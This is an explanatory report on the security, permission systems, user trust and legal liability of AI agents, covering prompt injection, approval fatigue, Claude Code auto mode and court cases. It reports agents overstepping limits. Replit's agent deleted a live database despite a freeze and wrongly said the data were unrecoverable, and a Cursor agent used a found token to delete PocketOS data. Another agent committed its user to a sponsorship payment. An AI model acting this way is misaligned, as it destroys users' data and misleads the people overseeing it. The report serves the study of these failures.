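In a much larger theft in 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which said they had used fake job interviews and one of its internal AI tools, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, adds that they had also tampered with a developer tool. This may not have been prompt injection, because someone who has taken over an engineer's account can misuse an AI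 tool directly, without planting text for it to read. Binance withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers, which fits stolen access at least as well as it fits planted instructions. The theft should not be counted as the costly example that Willison was expecting until investigators establish how the hackers used the AI tool.

Smaller losses may go unrecognised. Most of the 8,648 successful attacks in the later contest had to leave the agent's final answer looking normal. The record of the agent's actions might reveal the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. A user whose assistant has hidden a message or copied a file may blame her own memory or notice nothing. Users' reports will therefore tend to understate total losses, perhaps by a lot.

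### Mostly adoption

Deployment added little to the basic understanding of prompt injection. The email assistant that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023 already had all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The contests that later measured attacks and defences did not require attacks on real users.

Yet the trifecta did not get its name until June 2025, and the developers' association took another year to build it into its guidance. Security holes in live products contributed to its adoption. Willison had collected dozens of examples by then, and a list of familiar company names is more persuasive than a hypothetical assistant in a research paper.

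The delay also came from a trade-off between security and usefulness, which more evidence would not have removed. Parameterised queries let programmers stop SQL injection without removing anything that a website's visitors wanted. Following the Rule of Two means making an agent less useful or bringing back the human effort it was supposed to save. Developers could understand the danger and still prefer to sell the more useful product, especially while their competitors were doing so.

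Live use revealed how attackers behave. Nobody had a reason to attack agents until people were using them, so before agents were popular, nobody could have measured how many people would plant instructions for them, or known that website owners would be among the first to try. Attacks started slowly, which gave defenders more time than the contest results alone would have suggested. This knowledge came from a search of public pages, so defenders could gather it without waiting for customers to report thefts.

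The written security standard clearly tightened between 2025 and 2026, but practice moved in both directions. OpenAI offered stronger protection but left it off by default, while Anthropic let its coding agent do more without asking. Anthropic at least had a measured result to justify the change, which NASA lacked when it waived its launch constraint. Whether that result was enough depends on how well auto mode performs against attackers who have had time to study it.

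## Permission systems and the failure of constant approval

Meta's Rule of Two lets an agent have all three dangerous properties if a person approves what it does. Many other safety plans for agents also rely on a person reading a request and deciding whether to allow it. Coding agents have tested this approach heavily, because one session can involve hundreds of commands, and the results have been poor.

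Researchers had reason to expect that. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work from 2010 and 2012 which found that few people notice or understand permission screens when installing software, and that people accept familiar-looking consent requests without much thought. The paper adds that agents pose a further difficulty of their own, because an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds scratch files or the only copy of a customer's records.

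### Six designs and their costs

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy the code behind an online shop. The agent will read and edit files, run tests and install packages. A password for the shop's live customer database is stored on the same computer.

The simplest permission system asks the developer before every action. She can stop anything she recognises as a mistake, but she can't leave her desk while the agent works. She may also learn little from the prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts show only the raw command on a single line. After a few dozen harmless requests, many people develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve.

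She could instead list commands that may always run, such as the one that starts her tests, and others that may never run. This removes many of the dull prompts. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the list matches the text of a command, while the damage depends on its effect. The same program can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. These lists also tend to grow, because each click on "don't ask again" adds an entry that the developer may never review.

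An agent in a sandbox can work without asking for permission because it can't reach anything outside. Anthropic has reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But the boundary is hard to draw. If the tests need a file outside the sandbox, it blocks legitimate work, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers to run a command outside the sandbox lead users to turn it off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files the developer has put inside it.

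Limited credentials restrict what a login can do, whoever uses it. If the agent's password lets it read the shop's database but not delete from it, a bad decision by the agent does much less harm. But somebody has to work out in advance what access each task needs, which is more trouble than giving the agent one password that opens everything.

With separate test and live databases, the agent works on invented customer records and has no access to the real ones. The shop then has to maintain two databases and may miss faults that only real records would trigger. Someone still has to move the finished changes to the live shop.

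The last design leaves approval to a second AI model, which reads each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The model doesn't get bored, but it adds computing costs and makes its own mistakes.

Prompts, lists and screening models all depend on judging an action correctly before it runs. Sandboxes, limited credentials and separate databases reduce the harm when that judgement is wrong. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, and their findings support using both. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be fully repaired. People are more likely to post about failures than about uneventful use, so these figures show how failures happen but are weak evidence of how often.

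### Three accidents with live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing it. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also told Lemkin he couldn't recover the data, but that he did so himself. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin described the app as a demo, but the data were real and he lost about 100 hours of work.

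The freeze was only a written request to the agent. Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live customers, so nothing prevented the agent from changing the real records. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better tools for restoring old versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit now connects its agent's sessions to the development database and gives each published app a separate one. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that they still did not enforce a freeze.

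The second accident is disputed. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, reported that an Amazon coding agent called Kiro deleted and recreated a customer-facing system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed a user's misconfigured access and denied that AI was the cause. It said the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. But Amazon and the Financial Times largely agree about permissions. The engineer had broader access than expected, and according to the Financial Times, the agent had the same access and no second person had to approve the change. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

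Amazon responded by having a colleague review requests for access to live systems. This is a more promising use of human attention than asking a programmer about every command, because a colleague who reviews only a few requests has less reason to stop reading them.

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

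Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its interface for programs deleted data immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. The OECD entry lists significant data loss, but Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company had recovered all the customer's data. By 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) had announced the same 48-hour undo for programs, naming the accident as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. It already offered tokens with narrower permissions, but Abdelwahab admitted that customers could easily end up with one that was too broad, and promised to review the design.

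Software teams had long used separate databases, second reviewers and delayed deletion, and Railway already had the undo period elsewhere in its own product. The accidents gave companies a motive to adopt these remedies. They acted within days, partly because a missing database is hard to overlook. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, whereas a well-hidden prompt injection can go unnoticed. Customers also had little reason to object to the fixes. Hardly anyone will miss being able to destroy a live database irreversibly in one step, while the Rule of Two takes away something people want.

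Each company fixed its own product after its own accident, but the lessons did not spread far. Replit's accident was international news, yet Railway still allowed instant deletion when PocketOS lost its database nine months later.

### From 93% approval to auto mode

Approval fatigue took longer to notice, because no single approval looks like an accident. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of the prompts in its coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command. Users who tired of this could set up a sandbox or turn the prompts off altogether.

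Anthropic had also kept a log of misbehaviour by agents it used internally. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code project. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic traced all three incidents to models going further than the user intended while trying to help.

Its answer was auto mode, in which a second model screens actions for the user. Simple reading and edits inside the project run without screening, since the user can review and reverse edits later. Most other actions go to the screening model, or classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is tuned to err toward flagging. If it flags an action, it evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's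 explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the decision.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. A request to clean up some code, for example, does not authorise erasing its history.

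Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checked every action. It released the mode as an optional preview and, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, advised people to keep using it in isolated environments.

Five months later, on 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a 97% approval rate for permission prompts.

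A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic's data on users' other behavior is better evidence. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests, though people may reject a plan for reasons of taste as well as safety. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules for allowing commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips nearly all checks. A large share of users were therefore already letting commands run with little or no review.

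Auto mode has since become the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that, as of 12 November, non-interactive runs and the configuration for American health data still started in manual mode.

### A test of 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic based the August change partly on a controlled study. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Each worked with the agent in a specially built environment. At some point the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

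In Anthropic's totals, the testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%).

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through (bottom row). Combining the classifier with a person who clicks through prompts would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

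Testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people over a session. Still, the drop is what we would expect from approval fatigue. The early figure is perhaps more worrying, because even fairly fresh reviewers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

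The study is good evidence that constant prompts are a weak safeguard, but it is less informative about ordinary work. The testers may have been careless because they had no codebase of their own to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous and unrelated to what the agent had been doing, whereas the harmful actions in Anthropic's incident log usually looked like sensible next steps. In such cases, a developer who knows which database is live might catch an error that a classifier without that knowledge would miss. Nobody has published human results for the 52 real cases, so it is hard to know which check would do better on them.

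Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is closer to ordinary work but easier to misread. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and tasks, and another model graded the harm. Because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, auto mode's figure would also fall if it produced many more flagged sessions with only minor problems, even though no one would be safer.

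### A better safeguard or an abandoned check

Supporters of learning through release can fairly cite auto mode as evidence. Anthropic shipped a cautious default, saw in live use that people had stopped reading the prompts, and replaced the prompts with a check that did much better in its tests. Many users would realistically have had no check at all otherwise. Auto mode sets aside those users' broadest allow-rules, so the new default adds protection for them.

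Anthropic could have learned much of this without a public release, however. The incident log and the 52 difficult cases came from its own employees. The study used hired testers and could have taken place before anyone bought the product. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier with artificial cases, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Public use supplied the approval rates and the evidence from people's settings, which showed the size of a problem that older research had already shown was likely to exist.

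The less flattering interpretation is that Anthropic removed a human check because people had stopped performing it. In March, the company compared auto mode with a careful reviewer and conceded that auto mode might be worse. By August, it was comparing auto mode with an average user who clicks through prompts. Auto mode therefore succeeds partly because Anthropic lowered the standard, as NASA did. But careful review is also a poor standard, because almost nobody does it.

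A stronger complaint is that the study compared the classifier only with a bad form of human review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current tools for overseeing agents are poorly designed, and that a person in the loop helps only if they can independently see what is happening in it. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so their approvals could reflect habit or a deadline as easily as trust. This is also a problem for any permission system that learns from past approvals, because it would treat those clicks as genuine choices.

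People might catch more dangerous actions if agents asked for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that sending more actions for approval can reduce safety, though it relies on a model of a tiring reviewer rather than an experiment on people. As a rough example using Anthropic's rates, suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, four of them dangerous. If it asks about all 200 and a tired user stops 5% of the dangerous ones, she will stop 0.2 on average. If it asks about only the 20 most suspicious, including three of the dangerous ones, and she stops 17% because she is less tired, she will stop about 0.5. She catches more than twice as many with a tenth of the requests, but most of the dangerous actions get through either way.

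Asking users better questions might help more than asking fewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that approval of individual actions is already showing strain, and describes systems that let people review a plan in advance or flag irreversible actions. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen their actual effects. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed less of the user's attention without lowering the success rate. Because the system can't undo an agent's reading of a secret, it still asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

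Anthropic has kept some role for people. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users can follow this advice only if they know beforehand which tasks are high-stakes, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was supposed to be doing something routine.

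### Did permissions tighten or loosen?

Replit, Amazon and Railway each tightened their limits on agents after an accident. Agents can no longer take some actions they could take before, while others now require a second person or can be reversed for a time. These limits will probably outlast a habit of caution, because they don't depend on anyone staying alert.

Whether Claude Code's auto mode loosened the standard of approval depends on the user. The written rule is looser, since the agent now does more without asking. But auto mode is stricter for someone who had switched the prompts off and, judging by the study's evidence, for someone who approved them without reading. A developer who did check each command has loosened her own standard if she accepts the new default without thinking about it.

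Agents in auto mode have more freedom and run for longer, which gives them more chances to do harm. Among business customers who adopted it, users submitted about 25% more finished code changes. In the study, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier 116, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before the classifier let through as many as the testers did. A 25% rise in output is far too small to offset that difference. However, the classifier's flaws affect every user in the same way, while tired people differ in what they miss.

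There is less evidence for extending auto mode beyond coding. On 22 October Anthropic announced that the mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three plans. It had used its findings to strengthen the mode across its products, but the data it published were about Claude Code. Some mistakes outside coding, such as sending an email to the wrong person, are also harder to undo than mistakes in code, because programmers keep old versions of their work and can usually go back to them.

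## How users learn when to trust an agent

Auto mode screens an agent's actions but doesn't check whether the finished work is right, so the user still has to decide which tasks to hand over and which results to inspect. She will do this well if her trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the agent's reliability on the task. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea to research on industrial automation, which aimed to help operators decide when to rely on their machines. In that research, trust counts as calibrated only if the system's reliability causes it, so trusting a reliable agent because it writes confidently doesn't count.

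### How to spend a hundred checks

Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks for a user, 900 of them easy and 100 hard. It gets 2% of the easy tasks wrong and 30% of the hard ones, which makes 18 + 30 = 48 errors. The user has time to check 100 tasks and spots every error in them.

| What she checks | Errors she finds | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks chosen at random | About 5 | About 43 |
| The 100 hard tasks | 30 | 18 |
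| 100 easy tasks | 2 | 46 |

Knowing that an agent is right about 95% of the time doesn't help a user decide what to check, because the average doesn't show where the errors are. Checking at random is barely better than not checking, while spending the same effort on the hard tasks removes most of the errors.

She also has to recognise the errors in the work she checks. If she spots only half of them, 33 errors will get through even if she checks every hard task. Experience might teach her where the agent fails without making her any better at recognising the failures.

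### Feedback and its limits

People can learn which tasks an agent does badly only if they find out about its mistakes. A programmer knows within seconds if an agent's code doesn't run. If the code runs but occasionally charges a customer twice, she may hear about it weeks later or never. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel will probably notice a booking for the wrong week, but not that the agent overlooked a better hotel at the same price.

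Benefits can also appear before drawbacks. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), which summarises the results, these projects sped up in the first two months, but their code grew more complex and triggered more automated warnings over time. A team that judged the tool after two months would have seen mostly its advantages.

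*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback. Participants answered hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the early conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant later persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the assistant's record made no difference.

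The experiment used short conversations with a chatbot, and few real assistants are wrong every time. But it suggests that people learn little about an AI system's accuracy from repeated use unless something outside the conversation shows them whether the system was right.

The agent also changes while users are learning when to trust it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through a period when Anthropic released three frontier models in about five months. A developer who had learned in October which tasks the agent tended to fail at might have been checking the wrong ones by December.

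### What automation research predicted

Psychologists described the general problem decades before AI agents. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later experiments found that people watch a reliable machine less closely. They also found that people tend to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence, a tendency called automation bias.

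*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same lapses among people using a coding agent. The study gave 36 programmers six short tasks each. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

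Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed a defect and rated their confidence, they chose four or five out of five 79% of the time. Those who caught a defect had spent nearly twice as long on the task. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did, but skill in Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the size of that difference is uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

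A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. If the pattern holds, users of an agent that usually works will repeatedly become less careful between failures.

Experienced developers often leave defects like the ones in this experiment for automatic tests to catch. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 heavy users of coding agents, most of them at one large technology company, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Relying on tests saves a lot of time and works for any mistake the tests cover.

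### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

Developers' records can show how people's habits change over hundreds of sessions with an agent, which no laboratory study has done. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used such records from late 2025 and early 2026, before Claude Code had auto mode. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

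Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, in 32% of cases. Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

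That is plausible, but users who approve every step can refuse one, so they have less need to interrupt. Some of the rise in interruptions would therefore come from turning approvals off, even if users' judgement had not improved. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start. The old default required approval, so some may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. Most importantly, the data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

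Other evidence from the same study is more favourable. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is roughly what we would expect if users adjusted their trust correctly as the agent improved, though the success rate depends on another AI model's judgement of which sessions succeeded.

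In Anthropic's data on outside customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, which looks less like the targeted checking in the example above. Approving every step becomes impractical on a long job, so people supervise least closely where mistakes are probably most common. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions can direct a user's attention if they come at the right moments.

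A survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), also found that the freedom they gave an agent varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If trust followed the difficulty of the task, one would expect more variation between tasks. Still, 65% of the developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

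Code review offers a longer public record. When an agent proposes a change to an open-source project on the website GitHub, a person usually reviews it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such proposals between January and July 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of people's reviews.

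In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The proposals had not become shorter either. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably growing used to agents and inspecting their code less, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved during those months, approving more of their code was the right response.

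A second analysis of the same reviews weakens the case that reviewers grew careless. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found that later comments were just as specific and as likely to suggest a change as earlier ones. Reviewers did drift towards trust, but the rise in approvals was small by the usual statistical standard, and they were still approving little more than a third of the time.

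He and colleagues found some evidence on quality in records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company had set out to double its output with AI, and each reviewer came to handle about twice as many changes. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, yet the share that the company later had to undo or repair did not increase.

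Reviewers may have been commenting more than they needed to, or software may have done the work for them, since automated review came to cover more changes than human review. The company's figures also leave out any mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites less comforting data from the software vendor Faros, which tracked 22,000 developers. By May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per change had both grown several times faster than the developers' gains from AI. The two sets of records cover different companies and measures, and neither establishes whether people trusted the agents more than their reliability justified.

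### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Users can also be wrong about whether an AI tool helps them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in the first half of 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each. Most used Cursor, which includes an agent.

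Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could tell a long task from a short one, but they were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who finishes in two hours with AI never finds out how long she would have needed without it. The researchers found no clear sign of learning over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

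People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, cited in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), developers finished a small standard task 56% faster with AI but estimated the gain at about 35%.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut their time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The estimate for new recruits was a 4% cut, with an interval that also included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

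METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. If so, developers' belief that AI made them faster had become more accurate because the tools improved. The developers had not necessarily become better judges, since they had been just as confident when they were wrong.

In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowledge of the 2025 trial. If so, the trial's published results may have corrected beliefs that daily use had not, although METR's staff also do different work and may have overcorrected.

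### Which tasks people learn to judge

Users of coding agents have clearly become more trusting with experience. They have probably also become better calibrated about failures they can see, such as code that crashes or an agent that takes the wrong approach. There is little sign that experience alone helps them judge the risk of hidden defects, and the 2025 trial suggests that experience doesn't teach them how much time they save.

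Older research had predicted much of this, including that people check a machine less as it proves reliable. Live use also showed that full auto-approval roughly doubles over hundreds of sessions, and that people who stop approving steps may still interrupt the agent. But the experiments are still better evidence about the mistakes people miss, because the researchers knew where they had planted the defects.

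There is less evidence from other kinds of work. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals grew to trust an AI system even though they recognised its flaws. In one experiment in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), however, trust fell over 15 examples. Anthropic points out that programmers can test an agent's output before releasing it, whereas checking work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. Users in those fields could therefore learn more slowly from the same number of mistakes.

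Clearer displays may not be enough to help users judge when to trust an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that stated a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Telling people what they missed looks more promising. After participants had finished three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. Practice may explain some of the gain, and participants remained about as confident as before. Still, an employer could give similar feedback using planted errors, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing messages, so that staff could learn before an agent damages a customer's records.

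## Liability and insurance for what agents do

When an agent damages a customer's records, someone has to bear the cost. Courts decide who, and insurers let people pay in advance to cover the risk. Courts and insurers both depend on real incidents, but they need very different numbers of them.

A court generally rules only when someone with an actual grievance brings a claim. Later courts look to that decision, so one dispute over a small sum can settle a question for millions of people. An insurer has to charge enough to cover the claims it expects, which it usually estimates from losses across thousands of similar policies. Some legislatures have acted without evidence from either court cases or insurance losses.

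### The agent that bought a sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and promised that Heyneman would buy a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to keep him out. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

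No court ruled on the dispute, so it set no precedent. But if the organisers had sued for the full amount, and Heyneman had rented the agent from an events company (the deployer) that had built it on another developer's model, then Heyneman, the deployer and the developer could each have faced a claim on a different ground.

| Who might pay | Main legal ground | What the claimant would argue | Main difficulty |
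|---|---|---|---|
| Heyneman, the user | Agency | He let the agent negotiate for him, so its deal binds him | He had asked for access, and never mentioned a sponsorship |
| The events company, the deployer | Negligence | A careful company would have required approval for large payments | The company may not have foreseen this kind of deal |
| The developer | Product liability | The agent was defective, even if nobody was careless | This ground often excludes purely financial losses |

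Agency law binds a person to a deal that someone else makes on their behalf if they authorised it or led the other side to think they had. Software is not a legal person, so a court would have to apply this rule by analogy or treat the agent's messages as Heyneman's own. His instruction could support either side, since buying a sponsorship is one way to get a speaking slot. Yao thinks the crucial point is whether the payment was part of a plan Heyneman shared or something the agent chose without raising it with him. The best evidence would be the log of what he and the agent wrote and what the agent did.

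The difficulty with negligence is foreseeability. Neither a user nor a developer can predict the exact steps an agent will take, and Yao argues that this strains the usual test. Blycha, Myint and colleagues reply in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that only the *kind* of harm has to be foreseeable. They argue that deployers should already know such harm can happen, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published.

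Each published failure may make the next one harder to excuse, because it can put a company on notice. A report on a laboratory test can do this too, even if no customer has experienced the failure.

California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. The law does not specify how these parties should divide liability, but contracts often do, usually in the developer's favour. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, note that providers often disclaim consequential damages (the further losses that follow from a product's failure). The events company might therefore have to pay the organisers and recover almost nothing from the developer.

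### From an airline's chatbot to Amazon's shop

In the best-known early ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a traveller had relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the traveller about 812 Canadian dollars. The small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but lawyers around the world cite this one because the question was simple and the ruling was clear. However, the chatbot only gave information, and the traveller decided what to do with it.

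In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed on the claim that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable.

The first dispute over an AI agent to reach a federal appeals court was *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user by sending screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its shop, tried to block it, and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A company suing under this law must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon could hardly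 have brought this claim if the assistant had been used only in a laboratory.

In March 2026, a trial judge thought the question was close but sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. It held that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity's own servers never contact Amazon's. According to the law firm WSGR, the judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

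MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The dispute is still open, though on different grounds. Amazon returned to the trial court on 21 September with an amended complaint that relied on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, adds that Amazon had just blocked Meta's new agent, Muse, for breaking its conditions of use.

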